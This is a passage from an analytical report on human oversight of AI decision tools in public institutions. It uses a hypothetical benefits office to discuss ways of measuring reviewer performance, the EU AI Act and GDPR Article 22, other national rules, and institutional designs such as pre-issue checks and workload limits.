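The framework separates the task layer from the oversight layer. In the benefits office, the task layer includes the claims, the assistant, the caseworkers who use it, and the rules and targets they work under. The oversight layer includes the people who monitor that work, the tools they use and the way the office organises them. One person can have a role in both. The caseworker uses the draft to decide a claim and also checks the draft for faults, and has to do both in the six minutes.

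*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an overseer is someone who can step in but whose involvement is not required for every decision. The caseworker's compulsory signature therefore does not count as oversight. A team leader who properly monitors the day's decisions may then provide better oversight than a caseworker who signs each one without reading it.

Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer further, into at least three:

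- **Real-time oversight** corrects or halts individual outputs before they do harm. The caseworker replaces the outdated earnings limit in one draft.
- **Systemic oversight** looks for patterns across many cases and changes the AI system, the task or the organisation. An analyst notices that caseworkers keep making the same correction and has the supplier fix the assistant.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer uses claimants' complaints to insist on the repair if the supplier is slow.

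These layers need to exchange information. If 20 caseworkers each correct the earnings limit a few times and nobody collects their corrections, the assistant will keep making the mistake, and some faulty drafts will get through. The systemic layer can also find faults that no caseworker could see, such as a tendency to refuse one group of claimants more often than another.

For each layer, Gaube and colleagues suggest checking five things. Monitoring requires that the relevant information is available, that people notice it, and that they interpret it correctly. Intervention requires that people are able and authorised to act, and that the action is feasible at that moment. The first three expand on epistemic access, and the last two mainly on causal power.

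Gaube and colleagues tried a template based on the framework in four fields: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. By completing the template, an office could find such gaps before they cause harm. Nobody has yet shown that organisations that complete it make fewer harmful mistakes.

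### The moral crumple zone

Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do so. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares these people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. After an accident, the human operator nearest to the failure may take the blame despite having had only limited control over the system, which protects the technology's reputation.

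One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made the accident much worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. They misjudged the level because that tank stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe.

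Elish argues that this is more than ordinary scapegoating, because the way people design and certify a system can direct blame towards its operator in advance. Before Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to pilots who were used to monitoring it. Under certification standards, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. No certificate covered the interaction between the autopilot and the crew, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could officially have failed.

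The operator is not always blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the public learned that its software was at fault. The technicians could not have known about the malfunction, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the accidents became widely known. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form right after a highly publicised accident. The argument rests on a few famous cases and mostly American news coverage, so it does not establish how common moral crumple zones are.

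Suppose a newspaper discovers that the benefits office wrongly refused 30 claims because of the outdated earnings limit, and that the same caseworker signed every refusal. The office can point to the signatures and to its rule that caseworkers must check every draft. If it disciplines the caseworker but leaves the assistant, the six minutes and the target unchanged, the next caseworker will probably sign the same mistake.

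The caseworker is not necessarily blameless. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from real but unattractive options, and reading the files properly and missing the target may be a real one. On their account, several people can be responsible for the same harm, including the manager who set the target. The West Midlands investigation similarly covers senior people's oversight as well as the staff member who allegedly used the AI searches.

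A signature alone also does not satisfy the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that tracing is meant to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm, not just to find a culprit. Giving people a formal role without real power may even weaken their sense of responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on drone oversight, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash than participants with a meaningful choice.

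### Two reviewers who are hard to classify

Suppose a caseworker signs 50 of an AI assistant's drafts in a row without changing anything, and all 50 turn out to be correct. If 2 percent of the assistant's drafts are wrong, 50 in a row will all be correct about 36 percent of the time. The records would look the same whether the caseworker had read every file or none.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces harm. These 50 claims had no harm to reduce, so by that definition a careful caseworker and a careless one would achieve the same. Tracking and the four conditions correctly distinguish the two, because they depend on what the caseworker would or could have done if a draft had been wrong. But nobody can observe that difference while the drafts are right, just as the owner of a smoke alarm that has never gone off can't tell whether it works without pressing the test button.

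A longer record of overrides is more informative. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing it. That is too harsh for a short period. A caseworker who catches half of the errors would still have about a 37 percent chance of making no overrides in 100 drafts. Over a full year of 500 drafts, that chance falls below 1 percent.

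A second caseworker might overturn 20 percent of the drafts without being able to tell the faulty ones from the rest. If 10 of 500 drafts are faulty, this caseworker would correct two of them and wrongly change 98 of the 490 correct ones, leaving 106 wrong decisions instead of the 10 there would be without any review. Someone who only counted overrides might mistake this for unusually independent oversight. The caseworker has causal power and self-control, and may have excellent intentions, but lacks epistemic access. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns for this reason that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reviewing individual cases as well.

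Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, provides a measure that works for both reviewers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies it to AI systems that oversee other AI systems, but the calculation is the same for people. The measure combines a reviewer's catch rate, here called the hit rate *H*, with the share of correct drafts they overturn, the false-alarm rate *F*. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is then:

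*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The reviewer who overturns drafts at random rejects 20 percent of both faulty and correct drafts, so *d′* is 0. A caseworker who catches half of the errors and overturns 1 percent of the correct drafts has a *d′* of about 2.3. Someone who signs everything unread rejects 0 percent of both kinds. The formula needs a small correction here because *z* has no finite value at 0 percent, but *d′* is again effectively 0. This reviewer and the random one are equally bad at recognising faulty drafts, and differ only in how readily they reject a draft.

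### What an office could measure

An auditor could start with a checklist. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) give example items, such as whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. The benefits office could pass both checks and still allow only six minutes per draft. An auditor could instead test whether overseers detect and correct bad outputs. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that such tests require expertise and money, that the results may not carry over to other settings, and that it is unclear how often to repeat them. They suggest combining the two methods, using tests where a checklist gives no clear answer.

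The office already has part of what it needs to test its caseworkers' oversight. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, propose comparing an AI system's performance with and without oversight. The office can do this without sending any claimant an unreviewed decision if it keeps each original draft, so that its investigators can compare both the draft and the final decision with the right answer. But if 2 percent of drafts are wrong, a yearly sample of 480 claims will include only about 10 faulty drafts, too few to estimate what share of errors caseworkers catch.

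The test drafts the office might use for practice would solve this problem, because the office decides how many are faulty. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI that rates teaching videos and tested whether experts caught them. The experts caught 44 percent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct outputs, a *d′* of about 1.1. The study recorded separately whether they disagreed with an output and whether they then revised their own ratings, which they rarely did. The benefits office should also record separately whether caseworkers notice an error and whether they act on it, because noticing an error doesn't help the claimant if the caseworker signs anyway.

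No single figure would be enough, since each can look good when the oversight is poor:

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each draft | Whether the caseworker could have read the file | An open file may be unread |
| Override rate, compared with the assistant's error rate | Whether the caseworker ever disagrees | The overrides may be wrong |
| Share of planted errors caught | Whether the caseworker recognises a faulty draft | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
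| Share of correct test drafts overturned | Whether the caseworker does needless harm | Rare mistakes need many test drafts |
| Share of reported faults that the office fixes | Whether caseworkers can influence the process | Caseworkers may have stopped reporting faults |

Suppose each of the 20 caseworkers receives 20 faulty and 20 correct test drafts a year. At six minutes each, the 800 test drafts would take 80 hours. If a caseworker catches half of their 20 faulty drafts, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way, so the office could not fairly rank its staff by their results. For the whole office, with 400 faulty drafts, the margin is about 5 points.

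Planting errors in an AI's output is a useful test of the people checking it only where someone knows the right answer. An examiner could test whether colleagues notice an invented reference in an AI's feedback on an essay, but could not easily test whether they recognise an unfair grade. For judgements like grading, an organisation might ask people to explain some of their decisions without looking at the AI's output. Their answers would show whether they understood the case, but not whether they judged it well.

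The office could also use its test drafts to find out why caseworkers miss errors. On randomly chosen days, it could allow 20 minutes for every draft and compare how many planted errors caseworkers catch on those days and on ordinary ones. With 200 faulty drafts in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 10 percentage points. If caseworkers catch many more errors with the extra time, their main problem is the six-minute limit, which only the office can change. If they don't, the office should look next at their training, the information they have about the assistant, and the target.

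## What does the law require of the person and of the organisation?

Only the benefits office can change the six-minute limit, and whether the law obliges it to depends on the country and the date. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a change, but the relevant rules do not apply until December 2027. Some other laws already apply, though an organisation may be able to avoid them by having a person take part in the decision.

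### What the AI Act asks of suppliers and users

The main duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act concern systems that it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, according to *Essential Services Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. They also include some uses of AI in grading students, selecting job applicants and assisting judges. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The benefits office is the deployer of its assistant, and the supplier is the provider.

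Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider should also help overseers remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Awareness may not achieve much, since faulty advice misled the physicians in Pakistan despite their 20 hours of training. Article 14 also covers only what people are able to do with the system, so a provider could comply fully even if its customer's staff signed every draft without reading it.

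Article 26 applies to the deployer, which here is the office. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the office must choose overseers with the competence, training and authority they need, and must support them. It must also monitor the system, tell claimants that the system is in use, and keep any logs under its control for at least six months. If the office has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the supplier and the regulator.

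The caseworker who has six minutes per draft can edit it and may be well trained, so anyone who accused the office of breaking Article 26 would probably have to argue that six minutes is not adequate support. The article does not define support or mention time limits and targets, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. But a regulator could compare the office's targets and logs with the time it takes to read a file, without having to watch anyone work.

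The office would still have these duties even though a caseworker signs every decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system's purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and that human involvement does not change that purpose. A provider can claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, such as sorting the post. An assistant that drafts refusals would probably not qualify, because its output influences the decision on each claim. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

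### What the digital omnibus changed

The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, grading and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, came into force a week before that date and postponed them. The omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14 or Article 26.

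The delay was partly due to late technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Suppliers therefore still have no official standard for what Article 14 requires of them.

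If a supplier first put a system on the market before December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed, but a private employer could keep using an unchanged system indefinitely without complying. The benefits office could therefore keep its six-minute limit until August 2030 without breaking Article 26. It might have to comply sooner if the supplier replaced the underlying language model and a regulator considered that a significant change.

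For regulated products, the European Union also allowed the Commission to limit certain duties, including those in Article 14, where other product laws protect people equally well. The rules for building oversight into a hospital's diagnostic AI might therefore come from medical device law. This power does not cover the deployer's duties in Article 26.

The omnibus changed what Article 4, on AI literacy, requires. Since February 2025, providers and deployers had had to do their best to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The duty covers every AI system, including ordinary chatbots. Article 4 is the weakest of the three articles and the only one that already applies to the benefits office.

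### How the word "solely" invites a token human

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data is processed.

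Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An organisation could therefore have an employee approve each decision and argue that the article no longer applies. European data protection authorities rejected this argument in their guidance, which requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that predicted whether people would repay their debts. A person who was refused a loan asked the agency for details of their score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise there would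 have been a gap in legal protection, because the agency would have made no decision and the lender might not have known how the agency calculated the score.

By the same reasoning, the assistant's draft could count as the decision if caseworkers rely on it strongly. The court has not settled whether this reasoning applies to a draft letter produced and signed within one office. It also set no percentage for "strongly", though the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

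How often people agree with a system would be weak evidence by itself. According to an external audit cited by the EDPS, police officers followed the recommendation of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases. That figure means little without the system's error rate, so a court would learn more from tests of whether people catch planted errors.

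The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a wider package. They were still under negotiation when the AI omnibus took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### How other laws define a person's involvement

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". The Act doesn't fully define the phrase, but organisations must consider, among other things, how far they reached the decision through profiling (using software to evaluate a person's characteristics). Ministers can specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful.

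The Act also gave organisations more freedom to make significant decisions by software alone. They may now generally do so if they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as the medical records in a disability claim.

California's privacy agency has written a much more specific test, which businesses already using such technology must apply from 1 January 2027. Under its regulations, a person is involved in a decision only if they:

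- know how to interpret and use the technology's output;
- review and analyse that output, along with any other relevant information; and
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

A caseworker who signs drafts unread would fail the second condition, however much authority they had. A caseworker who checks the wage figures in six minutes but has no time to look up an exception would be a harder case. The conditions resemble the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues require, but they do not cover the reviewer's motives, so a target that rewards speed does not break them directly. California's rules would not help the claimant anyway. They apply to businesses, not public authorities, and cover decisions about such things as jobs, loans, housing, education and health care.

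US federal agencies follow White House memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. It treats AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety, even if a person oversees that decision. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who operate them, and provide suitable human oversight and a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to do this, and must stop using a system that does not comply unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum covers federal benefits such as Social Security, but not Nevada's unemployment appeals, which a state agency decides.

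### When the EDPS considers oversight real

The EDPS's 2025 paper covers working conditions in more detail than any of these laws. It explicitly offers no legal interpretation, and the EDPS supervises only the EU's own institutions, so a national benefits office could ignore it. But it might help a court or regulator decide what "support" means in Article 26.

The paper calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions. Reviewers need enough time, clear instructions about when to intervene, and training that includes examples of the system's failures. They must also be able to override the system without fear of consequences at work. If they rely heavily on its recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were autonomous. This advice resembles the SCHUFA ruling, but applies to how an organisation designs its safeguards.

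Oversight can fail even when people have formal authority, as it did in Polish job centres. From 2014 to 2019, the centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers were allowed to override it, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

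The EDPS recommends regular external audits of both the system and the people who review its output. It also suggests having a second reviewer for critical decisions and testing reviewers the way airports test security screeners. In those tests, software inserts fake threats into X-ray images and tells screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS is more cautious about checking only a sample of decisions.

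### Who could enforce each duty

| Rule | Who has the duty | Position in December 2026 | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Starts December 2027 for benefits systems | AI regulators, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Starts December 2027, or by August 2030 for public authorities' older systems | National AI regulators, with the same maximum fines |
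| AI Act, Article 4 | Provider and deployer | In force, but weaker since July 2026 | AI regulators, with penalties that mostly depend on national law |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Controller | In force | Data protection authorities and courts, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| UK rules on automated decisions | Controller | In force | The UK data protection regulator and courts |
| California's rules | Business | Existing uses must comply from January 2027 | The state privacy agency and attorney general |
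| Memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agency | In force | Mainly the agencies themselves and the White House budget office |

The caseworker has none of these duties. Under both the AI Act and the GDPR, each EU country decides whether and how far its regulators can fine public authorities. In some countries, a benefits office that breaks the rules might therefore be ordered to change its practice but not fined.

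### A refusal drafted on an unapproved chatbot

Suppose that in December 2026 a caseworker in an EU country photographs a claimant's payslips and a doctor's letter, and uses a personal phone to upload them to a chatbot the office has not approved. The chatbot drafts a refusal, which the caseworker skims and signs.

The caseworker has broken the office's rules and probably Article 29 of the GDPR, which forbids staff to process personal data except on their employer's instructions. The caseworker will likely face disciplinary action, and perhaps also penalties under national confidentiality law.

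The office may also be at fault. It is the controller even though it did not know about the chatbot, and Article 32 of the GDPR requires it to take steps to ensure that staff handle data only as instructed. An office that had explained its ban, provided a safe alternative and blocked chatbots on its own computers would have a much better defence than one that had only mentioned the ban in a handbook. The office may have to report the upload to the data protection authority as a data breach within 72 hours of discovering it. If the caseworker relied strongly on the draft, the office may also have broken Article 22, unless national law authorises automated decisions of this kind.

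Under the AI Act, the office currently has only the literacy duty, which it could probably meet with a reasonable training programme. If the same thing happened in 2028, the outcome would depend on how the chatbot's maker had described its product. According to the European Commission, whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose as the provider defines it. Under the draft guidelines, a chatbot would count as high-risk if its maker advertised it for almost any task and did not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the maker's examples or marketing promoted them.

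If the maker clearly and consistently excludes benefit decisions, the deployer might become responsible instead. A deployer who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. It is unclear from the guidelines whether uploading one claimant's file counts as such a change, and the European Commission is preparing separate guidance on the question. If it did count, someone in the benefits office would have to comply with Article 14 for a chatbot they cannot redesign.

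It is also unclear who the deployer would be. The Act defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", as quoted by the German engineering association VDE, and excludes personal, non-professional use. The office never authorised the chatbot, but the caseworker was not using it for personal purposes.

The chance of anyone finding out is small. The claimant receives an ordinary letter. If they ask under the GDPR whether the decision was automated, the office may truthfully answer no. The conversation is stored in the caseworker's account and on the maker's servers, so the office has no log to keep or inspect. Supervision would also be divided. Under the omnibus, the European Union's AI Office generally supervises a chatbot whose maker also built the underlying model, while national authorities supervise a benefits office that uses it. Either could investigate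 after a tip-off, but neither would normally see the refusal.

If the refusal was wrong, the error could still come to light on appeal or in the investigators' sample.

### What the law leaves open

Article 22 of the GDPR and its British equivalent apply whatever tool the organisation used to make a decision, so they can cover decisions made with an unapproved chatbot. They do not apply if a person was sufficiently involved in the decision. The AI Act's high-risk duties apply whether or not a person is involved, but only to systems with certain intended purposes.

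A common routine use may fall outside both. Suppose the caseworker asks a general-purpose chatbot for a draft, reads it against the file, changes two sentences and signs. The decision is probably not solely automated, and if the maker has clearly excluded benefit decisions, the chatbot is probably not high-risk. Yet the caseworker may have anchored on the chatbot's answer and missed an exception they would have found alone. Other rules, such as court rules on AI in legal filings, can fill part of this gap, but only for particular professions or documents.

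These laws also don't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be suitably accurate, but there is no equivalent requirement for the caseworker and the assistant together. Green has criticised oversight policies for relying on people to provide oversight that the evidence suggests they cannot provide well. The European Union now also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26. The Commission could use them to explain how much time an overseer needs and to recommend that deployers measure how many errors their overseers catch.

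## What can an institution control that a single user cannot?

A caseworker can correct the draft on their own screen. The benefits office can change the software that produces the drafts, the time caseworkers have to read them, and the conditions for sending a letter. It can make these changes without finding out who uses a chatbot. According to premise 5 of the argument that control is lost, controlling the process consists in controlling its users. That premise is false if changes like these can keep wrong decisions rare.

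### Green's case against relying on the reviewer

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals. By "human oversight" Green means only a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score. The documents take three approaches to it:

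- Twenty, all of them laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means or attach conditions to them, as Article 22 of the GDPR does.
- Fourteen stress that a person keeps discretion. Ten of these concern American tools that score criminal defendants or families reported for child neglect.
- Seven call for "meaningful" human input. The reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information.

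Green argues that people cannot do most of what human oversight policies expect. An institution can sometimes avoid a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer, though the SCHUFA judgment later narrowed this loophole in the EU. Reviewers with real discretion often use it badly. London police judged three times as many of a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were. When American judges departed from risk scores, it was frequently to detain defendants whom the algorithm had recommended releasing. None of the policy documents defines "meaningful" oversight precisely. Automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output.

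Green also objects that these policies make faulty algorithms look safe enough to adopt, and shift the blame to the staff who use them. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed its operators, and so did the police chief, who spoke of "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible than the detective, because they chose to put such a system into use.

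Courts have relied on judges' discretion in a way that Green considers circular. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it anyway. But a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so judges have no reason to consult one that is never allowed to change a sentence.

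Most of Green's evidence concerns scores and predictions from before ChatGPT, and later experiments are more mixed. The lung pathologists, for example, rarely made a harmful mistake by following their AI. But Green's proposal requires only that nobody assume reviewers succeed until someone has tested them, and the experiments since 2022 support that well.

### Evidence first, then public approval

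Green wants to replace this reliance on reviewers with "institutional oversight", which has two stages. In the first, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions would have to justify doing so in writing.

The agency first decides whether to use the algorithm in the decision at all. Green would rule out some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the software is. For other uses, the choice depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, and outsiders can inspect its code and training data.

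| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, using the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, using the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

In the benefits office, checking whether someone's wages exceed the limit needs almost no discretion, so well-tested software can do it. Judging whether a claimant had good reason to leave a job needs a lot of discretion, so under Green's scheme the office should not use an untested assistant for any part of it.

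If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that the combination works. Green suggests cheap laboratory experiments with members of the public to find the obvious problems, then experiments with the staff who would use the tool. The agency must also plan how to monitor staff and the tool together after adoption, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. The benefits office would therefore have had to test the assistant with its caseworkers before buying it, presumably giving them six minutes per draft.

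In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green's local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he would extend the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how the final version responds to them.

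In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a similar burden of proof for AI developers, arguing that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing certain training runs of the most advanced models.

### Tools that no agency adopted

Green writes about algorithms that an agency chooses to adopt. When a caseworker opens a chatbot on a phone, the agency hasn't made that choice, so there is no report to write and nothing for a council to approve.

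The gap between individual use of generative AI and reported organisational adoption is large. In *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public sector professionals in four regions, 65 percent of the European respondents used generative AI, but only 19 percent said their organisation had adopted AI. Some may not have known what their employer had bought. Still, according to the report, consumer tools let individuals bypass the procurement through which the public sector usually gets its technology. Supervisors used generative AI more than other staff did (77 percent against 62), so the managers who would have to enforce an approval procedure may be bypassing it themselves.

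Software can change after an agency approves it. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), an interview study in critical infrastructure, describes AI features that came into use within existing business software without a formal risk assessment.

Green's approach can still be useful if the agency applies it to the process as well as the tool. The benefits office cannot put every chatbot through a public review, but it can publish evidence of how often its finished decisions are wrong under caseworkers' real workloads and with whatever tools they use. If too many are wrong, the council can demand a different process without first establishing who used which tools.

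### Building distrust into the process

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at the Oxford Internet Institute, agrees with Green that the design of institutions matters most, and draws on democratic theory to describe that design. Democracies do not assume that people in office are competent and honest, so they hold regular elections, divide powers and let courts overrule officials. These safeguards give citizens a reason to trust those in office. Laux proposes the same "institutionalised distrust" towards people who oversee AI, who may lack the necessary skill or have incentives that conflict with their oversight role.

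He derives six principles from this idea:

- Justification: the office produces evidence that its reviewers can do their job.
- Periodical mandates: outside auditors rotate, so that they are not tempted to please a client in return for repeat business.
- Collective decisions: important judgements do not depend on one person.
- Limited competence: overseers have restricted powers and check one another.
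- Justiciability and accountability: people can challenge a decision and hold someone to account for it.
- Transparency: the office publishes how its oversight works and how well its reviewers perform.

The principles can conflict. For example, an office that replaces its auditors every two years loses what they have learned about its assistant. Laux expects the principles to work more reliably against bad incentives than against lack of skill, because a group of reviewers can amplify its members' errors as well as cancel them out. This is theory, and how much each principle reduces errors is an empirical question.

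Laux favours answering such questions by experiment. On a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), he said that an employer who gives an overseer written instructions must test the overseer afterwards to find out whether the instructions work.

### Changing the task instead of the instructions

University teachers had to consider this problem early because they can seldom see how a student wrote an essay. *Talk is cheap* (Corbin, Dawson and Liu, 2025) distinguishes two responses. Discursive changes are instructions that students can ignore. Structural changes alter the task, so their success does not depend on students understanding or obeying the rules.

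An article in Stuff (2025) gives paired examples of discursive and structural approaches. Telling students that they may use AI only to edit a take-home essay is discursive. Replacing the essay with a series of in-class writing tasks, where the teacher can watch the work develop, is structural. For programming, a teacher can tell students not to use AI, which is discursive, or hold an assessed conversation in which students explain the choices they made in their code, which is structural.

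Corbin and colleagues argue that rules that only tell students how they may use AI create an "enforcement illusion". Many universities label assignments red, amber or green according to how much AI they permit. Real traffic lights work partly because drivers who ignore them risk a fine, but a teacher usually can't tell which students ignored a label. Students who obey may be at a disadvantage, according to Times Higher Education's *Universities’ AI safeguards promote ‘enforcement illusion’* (2025).

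Instructions can also fail when people want to follow them. In *Why AI Guidelines Aren't Enough*, Requarth describes three years of teaching scientists to use AI responsibly. Some understood his guidelines perfectly but still could not keep to them. He explains that people need to know which uses are harmful, notice when they are about to slip into one, and have the energy to resist. Guidelines supply the knowledge, but they do little to help someone facing a deadline at two in the morning notice a harmful use or resist it.

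In the benefits office, telling caseworkers to "check the earnings figure before you sign" is a discursive measure. A structural alternative is a case system that calculates the figure directly from employers' wage records. The caseworker's chatbot may still get the figure wrong, but the decision doesn't use its answer.

Carrigan, in *We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes*, accepts the distinction but thinks Corbin and colleagues overstate their case. If most students want to learn and follow the rules, clear expectations help them do so. Rules also help people talk openly about AI and develop shared norms. Once an institution has stated its expectations, it can run more precise disciplinary procedures against people who ignore them. Carrigan, who has managed a large postgraduate programme, doubts that universities have enough teachers to watch students'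 work develop in big classes.

Offices need rules too, for example to keep medical records out of public chatbots. But an office should count a rule as a safeguard for claimants only if it would notice when people stopped following it.

### Better tools and more time

With an approved tool, the office can correct a fault such as the outdated earnings limit in one place. If the office keeps logs, it can also find and reopen every claim whose draft used the wrong limit, including any that a caseworker signed without reading.

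An institution's logs do not cover a chatbot on an employee's phone. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a model of such unapproved use, known as shadow AI, in which prohibition left nearly as much risk as the baseline measures did. The institution can reduce the need for unapproved tools by supplying better ones, since participants in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* named the lack of suitable approved tools as a reason for shadow AI. But supplying a tool does not end the use of others. In the Melbourne survey of 47 countries, which *Detecting Shadow AI* also cites, 70 percent of the employees who regularly used AI at work used free public tools, and 42 percent used tools from their employer.

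An institution can use network records to estimate how much unapproved AI use remains. In *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of British local councils, participants said that staff used ChatGPT "secretly", but one reported from the council's network traffic that the number of users was rising by well over a thousand a month. A council can tell from such a figure that its own tools or rules aren't working, even if it never identifies individual users.

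Workload limits affect every caseworker, whatever tool they use. If the case system assigns each person only as many claims as they can properly read, they have more time to check a draft and less reason to get one from a chatbot. This addresses the lack of energy that Requarth describes. The limit has to apply to the number of claims, because caseworkers could easily satisfy a rule that a draft must stay open for 20 minutes without reading it.

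### Checks before the letter goes out

A refusal has no effect until the office issues it, however the caseworker produced it, so the point of issue is a good place for a check. The case system could hold back any letter that cites a regulation not in force on the date of the claim, or that gives an earnings figure different from the wage records, whether the mistake is a caseworker's typing error or an AI hallucination.

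A rule requiring a source for every factual statement would probably have exposed the invented match in the West Midlands Police report. Courts have a similar chance to catch invented material when a lawyer files a document.

This kind of check works only for things a clerk or a simple program can verify. It can confirm that a regulation exists, but not that it applies to this claimant or that the caseworker hasn't missed an exception. It also doesn't cover work that never passes through an official channel, such as chatbot advice that a caseworker reads to a claimant over the phone.

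A second reviewer can look for subtler errors. Suppose 200 of the year's 10,000 drafts are faulty, and two reviewers each miss 20 percent of the faulty ones. If their mistakes are independent, both reviewers miss only 4 percent of the faulty drafts (0.2 × 0.2), so 8 faulty drafts get through.

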